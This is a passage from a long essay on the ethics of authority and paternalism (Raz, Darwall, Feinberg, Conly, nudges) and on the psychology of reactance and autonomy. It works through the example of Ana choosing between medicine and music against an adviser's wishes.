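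Gur's point matters most when the authority makes a mistake. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) quotes Raz as accepting that legitimate authorities make mistakes and that people should conform even then. Ana does better to conform because if she checked every dose for mistakes, she would be relying on her own judgement again and would change more correct doses than wrong ones.

Raz thinks authority can hold for one person and not another. A pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the law about which drugs are safe, though she should still defer about other things. Authority over a person also requires that the person be able to know that the authority knows better. An adviser with an excellent record that nobody could discover would have no authority over anyone.

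The most important limit here is Raz's independence condition, under which the normal justification thesis establishes authority only over matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. Nobody loses much by letting a committee set doses. But a woman has good reason to choose her own husband even if her parents would choose a better one, and the independence condition lets Raz say so.

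The condition doesn't specify which matters are of this kind, so an adviser could accept it and then insist that Ana's career isn't one of them. Scanlon wants to choose his own career because it should express who he is, and this reason helps to identify which matters qualify. If he is right, Ana can admit that the adviser would choose better and still deny that the adviser has any authority over her choice between medicine and music.

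### Following an adviser some of the time

Simple arithmetic can illustrate Raz's idea that authority covers some matters and not others. Suppose Ana and the adviser judge the same hundred choices, each between a right option and a wrong one. Ana gets 70 right and the adviser gets 90. If she always follows the adviser, she acts rightly 90 times. If she overrides the adviser whenever they disagree, she does what she would have done alone and acts rightly only 70 times.

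Now suppose Ana is the better judge of 20 of the choices, and that she can tell which they are. Perhaps they concern people she knows and the adviser has never met. She is right about 18 of them and the adviser about 12. The adviser's other 78 right answers must be among the remaining 80 choices.

| | The 20 choices Ana can identify | The other 80 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana decides | 18 right | 52 right | 70 right |
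| The adviser decides | 12 right | 78 right | 90 right |
| Ana decides the 20 and follows in the 80 | 18 right | 78 right | 96 right |

So Ana does best by following the adviser on most choices and keeping 20 for herself, even though her overall record is much worse than the adviser's. Eight of the adviser's ten mistakes fall among those 20. An adviser who argued "I am right more often than you, so you should always do as I say" would be reasoning badly, even if all that mattered was getting the right answer.

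But Ana gains only if she can pick out the right 20. If she picked 20 at random, she could expect to get 14 of them right and the adviser could expect to get 72 of the other 80, for a total of 86, which is worse than never overriding. Relying on feeling sure helps only if she is more accurate than the adviser on the choices she feels sure about. Someone who overrides an expert whenever she has a strong feeling may well do worse than someone who always defers.

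Raz's pharmacologist can mark off her 20 in advance, because they all concern drugs. Quigley argues that people often can't do this. In a hypothetical case, a government has sensibly divided its territory into districts during a pandemic and forbidden travel between them. A woman's relative is ill and can't get proper care, and he lives a few streets away, just across a boundary. She has no special knowledge of epidemics, but she can see that the officials' reasons for putting the boundary on that street had little to do with whether she should help him. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. She couldn't have listed the case beforehand, and if she checks every rule for such cases, the rules no longer replace her own deliberation.

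Quigley suggests that people should instead make a habit of obeying decent laws. A habit saves thought most of the time, but something striking can interrupt it, as a red light interrupts a driver who is steering without paying attention. Ana could likewise follow the adviser by habit and stop to think when something looked wrong. She would miss some of her 20 choices and sometimes stop for no good reason, so she probably wouldn't reach 96, but she wouldn't need a list.

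The calculation also counts every choice equally. Even with 96 right answers, Ana makes four mistakes, and a mistake about whom to marry matters far more than one about a phone contract. The calculation also treats her accuracy as fixed, but Mill would expect it to improve with practice, and she gets no practice at the choices she hands over. Finally, it assumes that being right is what matters in all hundred choices. If in ten of the 80 it is better for Ana to decide for herself than to be right, following the adviser in those ten would be a mistake even though it would raise her score.

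### Being right does not give anyone the right to command

Suppose Ana really should follow the adviser in 80 matters. If she doesn't, she is being foolish, but it seems odd to say that she has disobeyed. The philosopher Stephen Darwall based an objection to Raz on this point. He imagines that he would save more sensibly for retirement if he treated a financial expert's directives as orders rather than as advice to weigh up. The normal justification thesis seems to give the expert authority over him, yet Darwall thinks she obviously has no right to his obedience. If he spends the money on a boat, she can tell him that he's making a mistake, but she can't complain that he has defied her.

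Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that even if obeying another person would help someone comply better with their own reasons, this is the wrong kind of reason for the other person to have authority. If someone is offered a large sum to believe that the earth is flat, the money is a good reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence that the earth is flat. Similarly, a person may benefit from treating an expert's advice as orders, but that benefit doesn't entitle the expert to give orders.

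Raz agreed that the expert has no authority to command, but denied that his thesis gives her any. Once she has told Darwall which fund to choose, and he believes her because she is an expert, he knows as much as she does about that question, so he would do no better by treating her opinion as an order. According to McBride, the principle behind this reply is that the thesis doesn't apply to a matter if the instruction itself leaves both people knowing the same thing about it.

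Rules that coordinate people are different. Neither side of the road is safer until drivers settle on one, so a legislator who picks a side does more than report an expert opinion.

Raz's reply saves his thesis from the counterexample but makes it much narrower. Once Ana has read the committee's dosing rules, she knows the right dose as well as the committee does. On Raz's reasoning, the rules are then only very good advice, unless the hospital also needs its doctors, nurses and pharmacists to work from the same figures. It does, so the committee may keep its authority. By contrast, if the adviser tells Ana that medicine would be a better career and she believes it, she has received everything the adviser's expertise can offer her, and nobody else needs her to become a doctor so that they can plan around it. Like the financial expert, the adviser therefore has a claim to be believed but no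 right to command, and Raz and Darwall should agree on that.

Darwall's argument also helps to explain why the surgeon may give Ana orders. She agreed to follow the surgeon's direction when she took the job, and patients depend on a team that acts together. Neither reason requires the surgeon to be a better judge than Ana every time. If she had asked the adviser to choose for her, the adviser would have some standing too, but only on the choices she had delegated, and normally only until she took them back.

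### Broccoli and sovereignty

An adviser who admits to having no right to command Ana could still claim to act out of kindness. Paternalism is overriding or replacing a person's judgement for that person's own good. *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall, 2006) gives the example of parents who want their daughter to eat her broccoli. When she is very small, they may give her protests little weight except as a sign of how unpleasant she finds it. When she visits them in middle age, even continuing to urge her to eat it after she has said no would be objectionable.

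Her parents might reply that they have considered her autonomy and know that making her own decisions is good for her, but have concluded that green vegetables are better for her still. Darwall says they would almost certainly be wrong. His main objection, though, is that they fail to respect her, however much they care about her. She has the authority to demand that they let her choose, but they treat her autonomy as one part of her welfare, to weigh against the others.

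It isn't enough to promote people's autonomy. A teacher might do that by manipulating a student into a class that sharpens her thinking. If autonomy were only a good thing to produce, like health, the student would have nothing to complain about. But if she has a claim on other people not to interfere, the teacher has violated it, however well the class turns out.

*Autonomy, ethical* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) describes how many theorists derive duties against coercion, manipulation and paternalism from a general right to act on one's own judgement. Joel Feinberg developed one of the most detailed versions in *Harm to Self* (1986), a book about when the criminal law may protect people from themselves. He compares a person to a sovereign nation. A well-run country may not take over a badly run neighbour's ports, even if it would manage them better and hand over all the profits.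 It could not excuse itself by saying it had taken only one small port. Feinberg thinks each competent adult is sovereign over a personal domain, which includes her body and the main decisions about how she lives. Her right to decide within that domain takes precedence over her own good, so nobody needs to calculate whether interfering would benefit her.

Feinberg allows what he calls soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that aren't voluntary enough to count as their own. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, someone may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and still wants to cross, Feinberg would let him go. A choice has to be more voluntary when more is at stake. A person can order a third dessert on impulse, but a surgeon should make sure that someone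 who asks for an irreversible operation is sober, informed and not in temporary despair.

In Ana's case, soft paternalism would allow the adviser to do little. If she had accepted the conservatory's offer during a high fever, the adviser could ask the conservatory to wait until she recovered, but couldn't enrol her in medicine if she still preferred music once she was well.

The comparison with nations has weaknesses. People disagree about where a personal domain ends, since almost everything a person does affects someone else, whereas national borders are mapped. It also seems extreme to treat a small intrusion as the same kind of violation as a large one. Someone who hides a friend's cigarettes for an afternoon has perhaps done something wrong, but most people would forgive it if it worked. How much soft paternalism permits also depends on how strictly one judges whether a choice is voluntary.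 If any mistake or bad habit makes a choice less than voluntary, soft paternalism will permit nearly everything that Feinberg meant to rule out.

### The insult in taking over

Feinberg's account explains what the adviser takes from Ana better than it explains why the experience is so galling. Seana Shiffrin finds the answer in the attitude behind paternalism. As Darwall reports her view, the worst thing about a paternalist is that he puts his judgement in place of someone else's, and so fails to respect her as an equal, not that he restricts her freedom in her own interest.

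Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) defines paternalism more broadly than most writers do. On her account, a person can act paternalistically without aiming at anyone's good, by taking over a matter that belongs to someone else because he thinks he would handle it better. Her account also implies that some conduct that looks paternalistic is not. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract, such as one that charges a poor family many times what a refrigerator is worth. A judge who refuses because he is unwilling to let the seller use the court to exploit people isn't replacing the family's judgement with his own, as he would be if he refused because he thought they were foolish to sign.

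Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), also defines paternalism by its motive. On his definition, someone acts paternalistically if he tries to improve another person's life because he doubts that she would make the right decision for herself, even with the relevant information. This doesn't require coercion. If a government subsidises opera tickets because it expects citizens to spend the money on something worse, it is being paternalistic, even though they remain free to stay at home. Quong thinks paternalism is wrong, at least without special justification, because citizens should treat one another as able to form and pursue their own idea of a good life.

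People can be right about someone's abilities and still insult her by what they do about it. The adviser's low opinion of Ana's judgement is correct, since she is right 70 times and the adviser 90, and she may know it. But acting on that opinion can still insult her. Similarly, a passenger may be a much better driver than his friend, and she may cheerfully agree, but he would still be out of line if he took the wheel while she was parking, because he would be acting as if being the better driver made it his turn to drive.

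If he grabbed the wheel to stop her hitting a child, she would have no such complaint, because he would be protecting someone else. If he grabbed it because she had fainted, she would probably thank him. The accounts based on insult explain these cases well, but they do less well when nobody notices the paternalism. If the adviser persuaded the conservatory to reject Ana and she never found out, she wouldn't feel humiliated. Shiffrin and Quong can reply that the adviser's reasons were disrespectful whether or not she learned of them, but Feinberg has a simpler explanation, which is that the adviser interfered with something that was hers to decide.

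### When Scanlon would allow it

Feinberg's sovereign has a right to every decision in her domain. Scanlon instead starts from what a particular choice is worth to the person who has it, whether as a means, as self-expression or as a mark of competence, and uses this to say when a law that restricts people for their own good is likely to seem justified. He gives four conditions:

1. People who make a certain choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss.
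2. The circumstances seriously undermine the usefulness of choosing as a way of avoiding that loss.
3. People would lose very little opportunity to express themselves.
4. The tendency to choose badly is so widespread that the law doesn't single out any group as inferior.

A law against selling lead paint for nurseries is easy to justify. The harm is severe, parents can't see lead, hardly anyone expresses themselves through what their paint is made of, and the law singles no one out, because everyone is equally bad at detecting lead. The adviser's plan for Ana is hard to justify. A disappointing career in music would be a real loss but perhaps not a very serious one, Ana is a fairly good judge of her own life, few choices express more about a person than a career, and the adviser is singling her out.

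Scanlon thinks that resentment of paternalism is most bitter when people disagree about whether the choice was foolish. A mountaineer who reads that climbing is an error of judgement thinks that lawmakers have mistaken her values for incompetence. People have less reason to resent laws on wages and working hours, which critics sometimes also call paternalistic.

Having a choice can also matter to someone who doesn't want to make it. A patient may not care which of two nearly identical antibiotics she takes, and may intend to let the doctor decide, but still want him to ask so that she can hand over the choice herself.

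Lawmakers can't find out how much each choice matters to each citizen. Scanlon says that moral argument therefore relies on normalized values, his term for rough standards of how much a kind of choice usually matters. People generally care a lot about choosing whom they live with and much less about choosing what other people eat. Using such standards is sensible, but it is hard on anyone with unusual values. Most motorcyclists lose little from a helmet law, but one who rides for the feeling of wind in his hair loses more than the standard allows for.

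### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly thinks that all these writers give choice too much protection. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that governments should sometimes force even competent, informed adults to do what is good for them. She takes people's own goals as given and argues that people are bad at reaching them, so her argument doesn't require officials to know what makes a life good.

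Conly draws on several decades of research in psychology and behavioural economics, much of it by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that people make predictable mistakes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600. 72% chose the certain one. Another group read about the same programmes, reworded in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under one and there was a one-third chance that nobody would die under the other. In that group, 78% preferred the gamble.

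People are also too optimistic about themselves. Ola Svenson (1981) found that 93% of a group of American students placed themselves in the more skilful half of drivers. And people often fail to do what they know is good for them. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 69% of adult American smokers in 2010 wanted to stop and 52% had tried to in the past year, but only 6% had recently succeeded.

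Conly argues from such evidence in roughly these steps:

1. People often choose means that defeat their own long-term ends, and not only when they are ignorant, drunk or upset.
2. Warnings and education don't reliably prevent this, because knowing about a bias seldom removes it.
3. Some of the results, such as lung cancer or poverty in old age, are very bad and hard to reverse.
4. People would reach more of their own ends if the government removed certain options.
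5. So the government should remove them, when the benefits are greater than the costs.

She sets four conditions on any such law. It must prevent something that really conflicts with people's long-term goals, it must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological burden of being compelled, and there must be no more efficient way to get the same result. She thinks a ban on cigarettes would meet them. She also defends bans on trans fats, limits on portion sizes and rules that make people save for retirement.

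Conly argues that laws based on people's biases aren't insulting, because the biases affect everybody, including legislators and philosophers. It would be insulting to tell one group of people that they couldn't manage their lives while everyone else could. In her view, respecting people means treating them as they are, and leaving someone to die of a habit he has been trying to give up for twenty years doesn't show him respect. She also points out that most people already accept a good deal of paternalism. For example, they can't buy many medicines without a prescription, and few of them find this humiliating.

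### How strong the case is

There is good evidence that people make systematic mistakes, but it doesn't show that bans are the only way to help them. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive test. People reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages, and 46% of the time when they used plain counts, such as 8 women out of every 10. Most answers were still wrong, but that is a large improvement for a change of wording. Conly's own efficiency condition requires governments to try such remedies where they would work as well as a ban.

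Officials have biases too, as Conly admits, and some have worse motives than the people they protect. She replies that legislators have time, data and expert help that a shopper lacks, and that they aren't craving a cigarette when they make decisions about smoking. This is a fair reply for cigarettes and pensions, where the facts are well established and most people want the same thing. It is a much weaker defense of regulating careers, because whether Ana should study music depends mostly on facts about her in particular.

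People whose goals differ from the majority's have a stronger complaint. If 69% of smokers say they want to stop, 31% don't say so. Some of them may be deceiving themselves, but others may have decided that they would rather smoke and risk dying earlier. A ban helps smokers who want to quit do what they already want, and they might even vote for it, but it imposes someone else's goal on smokers who are content to continue. Conly can argue that the benefits to the majority outweigh the loss to contented smokers, and perhaps they do, but she can't claim that the law is only helping those smokers get what they want.

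Feinberg and Darwall would object to an earlier step in Conly's argument, where she shows that people are bad at something and concludes that others may take it over. Darwall's financial expert was better at managing his pension and still had no right to command him, so a government needs some reason beyond competence to think it has that right. A democratic government may have one if its citizens have voted to bind themselves and can vote again. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and his sailors didn't wrong him by ignoring his shouts. Voters who support compulsory saving because they know they would otherwise spend the money are doing something similar, but those who voted against it didn't agree to be bound.

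Conly's case is therefore strongest when people already have a goal, keep failing at it for reasons they would disown, and lose little by giving up the choice. Nicotine addiction often fits this description, especially when people start smoking as teenagers. Ana's career doesn't, because she is still working out her goals, and an official can't advance them by settling the question for her. This also makes Mill's worry that people's judgement will weaken without practice more serious for careers than for cigarettes, since buying cigarettes rarely develops a smoker's character.

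### Whether nudges escape the objections

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hoped to get many of the benefits of paternalism without the coercion. In *Nudge* (2008), they define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria nudges its customers if it puts fruit at eye level, but not if it stops selling cake, because that removes an option.

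Retirement saving is the best-known example. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Before the change, fewer than half of new employees joined. Afterwards, 86% were in the plan. But many also kept the low contribution rate and cautious fund that the company had set as the default, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. So a nudge that got people to save may also have led some to save too little.

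Feinberg's objection largely doesn't apply to nudges, because an employee who can leave the plan by ticking a box still has the right to decide. The objections of Shiffrin and Quong are harder to answer, because they never depended on coercion. If the company changed its form because it thought its staff would manage their money badly, it was acting on the same low opinion of them as a government that made saving compulsory. The employees might mind less because they can leave so easily, but that only makes the insult smaller.

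A common defence is that someone has to arrange the options. A cafeteria must put something at eye level, and a company must do something about employees who never return the form. This is true, so nobody can object to defaults as such. But some defaults are more respectful than others, because a company can choose one that most employees would pick after thinking about it, or one that suits the company.

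How a nudge works also matters. A reminder that the deadline is on Friday, or a label that gives the calories in a sandwich, draws someone's attention to a consideration and leaves her to weigh it. A default mostly works because people put things off, or assume that whoever wrote the form knew best. The employee could have weighed the real reasons and left the plan, so the company hasn't determined her choice from outside, but it was relying on her not to think about it. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), argue that influences of this kind can threaten people's control over their own choices even when every option remains open. Thaler and Sunstein answer that governments should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. That rules out the worst abuses, but a government could meet this standard without explaining the nudge to the employee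 when she fills in the form.

Conly argues that nudges are too weak because the people who most need help can ignore them. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, partly supports her. It compared nudges published in academic journals with those that two large American nudge units had tried. The published nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while the nudge units' raised it by 1.4 points. A small effect can still be worth having when a letter costs almost nothing, but a nudge that weak can't replace a justified ban.

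An adviser who wanted to nudge Ana might hand her a form with medicine already ticked. She could change it in a second, and if she noticed the tick and thought about it, she would lose nothing. But a company needs a default because some employees will never answer, whereas Ana has until the end of the month and fully intends to reply. The adviser could leave both boxes empty and tell her why medicine looks better. The tick would make a difference only if she didn't think about the choice, which she has good reason to do.

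## Reactance: how people respond to a threatened freedom

If Ana noticed the tick beside medicine, she might cross it out even if she had been starting to favour it. The tick doesn't take away any of her options, but someone has tried to decide for her and she wants the decision back. Psychologists call this reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is threatened or lost. They have studied it since Jack Brehm published *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* in 1966, mostly by telling people what to do or think and seeing how they respond.

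### From the threat to the response

Brehm described a sequence, which Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, divide into four parts:

1. A person believes she has a certain freedom. She must know about it and feel able to use it.
2. Something threatens the freedom by making it harder to use, or removes it altogether.
3. She enters an unpleasant state that drives her to get the freedom back.
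4. She tries to restore it.

Freedoms here include holding an opinion as well as doing something. Even a friendly act, such as a favour, can arouse reactance if the recipient feels under pressure to return it. The threat doesn't have to come from a person, so the theory applies equally well if Ana's adviser is a computer program.

Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the freedom is more important, when the threat is more severe, when the threat affects a larger share of the person's freedoms, and when nothing else would meet the same need. Taking away a hungry person's only sandwich should provoke her more than taking one of six. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, experiments support the prediction about severity, but few researchers have tested the predictions about the share of freedoms and substitutes. People also seem to differ in how prone they are to reactance. In one experiment,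 a message that described COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory aroused more reactance than one that described it as voluntary, but only in people who had scored high on a questionnaire about resisting rules and advice. Some psychologists doubt that such questionnaires measure much more than mood.

The most obvious way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. After the legal drinking age in the United States rose from 18 to 21, college students who were now underage drank more. Psychologists call this a boomerang effect. A person may also come to value the forbidden option more, or turn against whoever made the threat. If the adviser told Ana that she had to study medicine, she might accept the conservatory's offer, find music more appealing than before, or come to dislike the adviser. People can also restore a freedom less directly. A student who can't drink may watch friends do it,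 or use some related freedom instead.

Psychologists are less sure why a forbidden option becomes more attractive. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) suggest that people judge how well something serves one goal partly by how badly it serves another. On this account, ice cream seems more enjoyable the worse it is for a diet, and a boyfriend becomes more appealing when a mother disapproves of him. They acknowledge that theories of what drives reactance are incomplete.

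They also describe a later theory by Brehm that people put little effort into a goal that is very easy or has become impossible. This could explain why people resist a restriction more just before it takes effect than afterwards. Ana might fight hardest while the conservatory was still holding her place, and stop minding once it had given the place away, even though her loss was then complete.

### An order to defend one's own opinion

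In *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) told people to argue for something they already believed. Ninety-nine women studying psychology at Duke University came to the laboratory in pairs and marked how far they agreed with 15 statements, each on a 31-point scale. The experimenter said they would write short essays on five of these issues. The first was whether the federal government should stop aiding church-run schools.

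The women then drew slips of paper to decide who would choose which side to defend. The draw was rigged so that each woman learned her partner would choose. Each sat alone until a note arrived, supposedly from her partner but actually from the experimenter. The note always named the side she had favoured on the questionnaire.

One group got a polite note that said "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you". The other two groups got an order that said "I've decided we will both agree with this". (Women who had disagreed with the statement got notes with "disagree".) One of these two groups expected their partner to choose for them on all five essays, and the other only on the first. Before writing anything, the women marked their opinion on the first issue again.

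Sensenig and Brehm left out nine women, mostly because their first answers were already at the end of the scale, and then compared the three groups. Those who got the polite note moved 1.37 points further towards the side they already favoured. Those who got an order about one essay moved 0.27 points away from the side they favoured, but the difference between these two groups could have been due to chance. Those who expected orders about all five essays moved 4.17 points away, clearly differing from both other groups.

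The women in the last group seem to have moved away from their own opinion because someone told them to defend it. On average, though, both those who had agreed with the statement and those who had disagreed stayed on their original side of the scale, only closer to the middle. Women in all three groups rated the partner about equally likeable and competent, so those in the last group probably weren't just reacting to someone they disliked.

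Sensenig and Brehm considered whether the women were angry and took it out on the church schools. But the women who had wanted to end the aid moved towards letting the schools keep the money. The order might also have lowered the women's self-esteem and made them state their views more timidly, but their confidence in those views tended, if anything, to rise with the threat.

The result may not be reliable. *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, describes two experiments with the same design. The main analysis didn't support the prediction that people's opinions would shift further when more of their freedoms were at stake. Opinions shifted moderately away from the note in every condition, but something other than the threat could have caused this.

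### Anger and negative thoughts

Sensenig and Brehm inferred reactance from the change of opinion it was supposed to explain, and Brehm continued to think that nobody could measure it directly. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) notes in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that without a direct measure, researchers could too easily blame reactance whenever a message failed to persuade.

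James Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005) tried to measure reactance in two experiments, one about flossing and the other about students' drinking. Participants read a message that was either more or less threatening to their freedom, then rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it had made them. They also wrote down what they were thinking as they read. Research assistants split these notes into separate thoughts, removed expressions of feeling and anything irrelevant, and counted the negative thoughts about the message.

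Dillard and Shen then compared four accounts of reactance. It might consist only of anger, only of negative thoughts, of both with separate effects, or of both so closely combined that nobody could separate their effects. The last account fitted the results best for both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. A later meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants reached the same conclusion.

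But people can be angry and critical for reasons that have nothing to do with freedom, such as an insult or a poor argument. Reynolds-Tylus also mentions bad grammar and ugly fonts. Researchers therefore usually check first whether participants felt the message was trying to make a decision for them. Even then, the cause of the reaction isn't always clear. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an experiment on cannabis in which the controlling message said that only complete idiots would do drugs. Teenagers who disliked it may have minded the insult more than the threat to their freedom.

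### How large the effects are

The most detailed figures come from *Message effects on psychological reactance (2025)*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 by Li Zixi and Jingyuan Jolie Shi, published in *Human Communication Research*. Li and Shi report correlations, which run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. The last column below converts each correlation into a comparison between two readers picked at random, where 50 means no link, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

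| Link | Correlation | Variation explained | In 100 random pairs of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | 0.21 | 4% | The one who read the forceful message is angrier in 62 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | 0.17 | 3% | The one who read the forceful message has more negative thoughts in 60 |
| Anger and persuasion | -0.23 | 5% | The angrier one is less persuaded in 57 |
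| Negative thoughts and persuasion | -0.18 | 3% | The one with more negative thoughts is less persuaded in 56 |

These effects are small. Someone who knew only which of two readers was angrier could guess which one the message had persuaded less only a little better than by tossing a coin. Only about 5% of the variation in persuasion is associated with anger. If forceful wording reduced persuasion only by making people angry, the correlation between wording and persuasion would be about -0.05 (0.21 times -0.23), an effect that would be very hard to notice in any one reader.

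The link between anger and persuasion may also be only partly causal. Experimenters decide who reads which message, so the wording probably causes some of the anger. But anger also depends on the reader, and a heavy drinker who already disagrees with a message about alcohol is likely to be both angrier and harder to persuade.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found much the same pattern, though results varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a report on the work, describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but relatively weak. Messages with more threatening features, such as "must" or exclamation marks, didn't produce stronger reactions than messages with fewer. Petrova adds that even weak effects could matter to public health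 if they built up over years of bossy advice.

A message can persuade angry readers less than calm ones and still persuade them a little. The correlations therefore don't establish the claim in *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's press release about Li and Shi's work, that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what a message asks. Messages do sometimes backfire. Bessarabova (2010) found that a strong threat to freedom moved both attitudes and intentions away from what the message urged. But Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, found no evidence across studies that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change backfires, even though it may arouse reactance in some people.

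### Reactance without a loss of autonomy

This evidence supports a modest version of the argument's first step, that people care how they come to make choices. It gives much less support to the idea that people resist because they value governing themselves by their own reasons. In the typical experiment, one group reads that they must cut down on drinking and another reads that they could consider it. The wording changes how free people feel, though both groups are equally free to ignore the advice.

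Rosenberg and colleagues report that adding "The choice is yours" to a message can reduce reactance, though it sometimes has no effect or makes reactance worse. Offering more than one way to comply also helps. People who read a threatening message about skin cancer reacted less badly when it recommended sunscreen or protective clothing than when it recommended only one of them. An adviser could therefore offer Ana a choice between two medical schools, which might calm her down even though she wanted to study music.

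People can also lose autonomy without feeling any reactance. When the brainwashers replaced Beth's values overnight, she woke up content. If the adviser lied that the conservatory had withdrawn its offer, Ana would be disappointed but wouldn't know there was anyone to resist. In Brehm's theory, people feel reactance only over freedoms they believe they have, so a woman brought up to believe that her husband makes the decisions may feel none. Uncertainty may also keep people from noticing a threat. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a study in which people who felt safe and certain reacted worse to a controlling message than to a supportive one, while people who felt uncertain reacted about the same to both. Ana might therefore resist her adviser least when she was most confused and most needed to think the decision through.

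People also show reactance to good advice. Much of the research concerns messages that are plainly good for people, such as advice to floss or drink less, and the women at Duke became less favourable towards an opinion they already held. Reactance can even spread to matters unrelated to the original setback. In an experiment that Schumpe and Leander describe, American gun owners who had failed a mental task became more supportive of broader rights to carry guns.

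This makes people who are prone to reactance easy to manipulate. If Ana reliably did the opposite of what she was told, the adviser could get her to study medicine by forbidding it. Therapists have tried reverse psychology by encouraging patients to keep up their symptoms, with mixed results. An anti-smoking campaign in Florida had more success by portraying cigarette companies as manipulative, so that teenagers could rebel by not smoking.

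Schumpe and her colleagues developed a subtler technique. Before showing people an advertisement, they showed them a decoy and let them say what they thought of it. These people felt less reactance towards the advertisement and liked the product more. Warning them that someone was about to try to persuade them made them resist the decoy more strongly, but also made them more willing to buy the product. Resisting the decoy could let them feel that they had stood up for themselves.

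Brehm's defenders could reply that reactance is still useful as a warning. People who say "you must" are often trying to take over a decision, and it may be better to resent some harmless leaflets than to miss a real threat. This is plausible, and it gives Ana a reason to check, when she feels annoyed with her adviser, whether she has anything to object to.

### Resisting in order to understand

On this argument, people resist decisions handed down to them partly because they want to understand them and be able to revise them. The adviser might write to Ana that she must study medicine and set out all the reasons, or write that the choice is entirely hers and that medicine would be better, without explaining why. She will mind the first letter more if she mainly wants to protect her freedom, and the second more if she mainly wants to understand.

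The standard experiments can't detect the second kind of complaint. They vary how forcefully a message is worded and try to keep its information the same, so any difference between the groups must come from the force. The Duke experiment is an especially clear case because the women already had an opinion, and presumably reasons for it, before the note arrived. They didn't change their opinion because they lacked understanding.

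The usual measure of reactance may even count a wish to understand as reactance. Reynolds-Tylus gives "Is this claim true?" as an example of a thought that coders find hard to classify. Someone looking for an excuse to reject a message might write that, but so might someone who wants to know whether to believe it. If coders count the question as negative, they will record reactance in both cases.

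*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* discusses three motives for resisting a message: threats to freedom, reluctance to change and concern about deception. A wish to understand isn't one of them, but it could be a reason for the concern about deception, since people who can't check someone's reasons have to rely on that person's honesty.

*Beyond Standard Defaults* reports that defaults accompanied by a reason encourage people to buy green products by reducing reactance. Shoppers may have resisted less because they understood the default, which would fit the argument. But giving shoppers a reason also treats them as people who can make up their own minds, and they might appreciate that even if they skipped the explanation. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to vary the reasons and the freedom to refuse independently, and test whether people had understood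 the reasons.

There is some evidence that a lack of understanding often isn't why people refuse. Rosenberg and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree to a request if it ends with "but you are free to refuse", even though those words give no reason to agree. But people may need little explanation for a small favour, and Ana would have far more to understand before she gave up music.

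## The psychological need for autonomy

Most experiments on reactance measure momentary annoyance, so they can't show whether spending years carrying out other people's decisions harms people. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan believe it does. According to their self-determination theory, which grew out of experiments Deci ran around 1970, people need autonomy much as they need food, and they suffer without it even if they never ask for it.

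### What counts as a need

In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) name three psychological needs: competence, relatedness, and autonomy. Competence means being able to do things well and affect one's surroundings. Relatedness means caring for other people and being cared for. Autonomy here means acting willingly, in line with one's values, and feeling that the action is one's own.

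Psychologists used to apply the word "need" to almost any motive. Henry Murray's 1938 list included needs for dominance and self-abasement. Deci and Ryan reserve the word for what people must have to grow and stay psychologically healthy. We know that plants need water because they thrive with it and wilt without it, and Deci and Ryan think psychologists can identify human needs in the same way. They expect people in every culture to have the same three needs (autonomy, competence and relatedness), whether or not they value them. They say that nobody develops healthily if any of the three is unmet.

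People's wants are therefore a poor guide to their needs. On this theory, someone who is desperate to control everything has probably had too little autonomy in the past, just as someone who thinks constantly about food may have gone hungry. Hunger usually grows until a person eats, but people who lack autonomy often adapt and stop looking for it. So self-determination theory could be true even if many people didn't care how they come to make choices. If it is true, it supports the conclusion of the four-step argument more than the first step.

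Deci and Ryan complain that other psychologists confuse autonomy with independence. A person who relies on others is dependent, but she can still be autonomous if she does so willingly. Ana would be acting autonomously if she asked a friend for advice, found it sensible and took it. She would be less autonomous if she crossed out the tick beside medicine only because the adviser had put it there, since Deci and Ryan count defiance, like compliance, as a way of being controlled. So a person experiencing reactance may be losing some of the autonomy she thinks she is defending.

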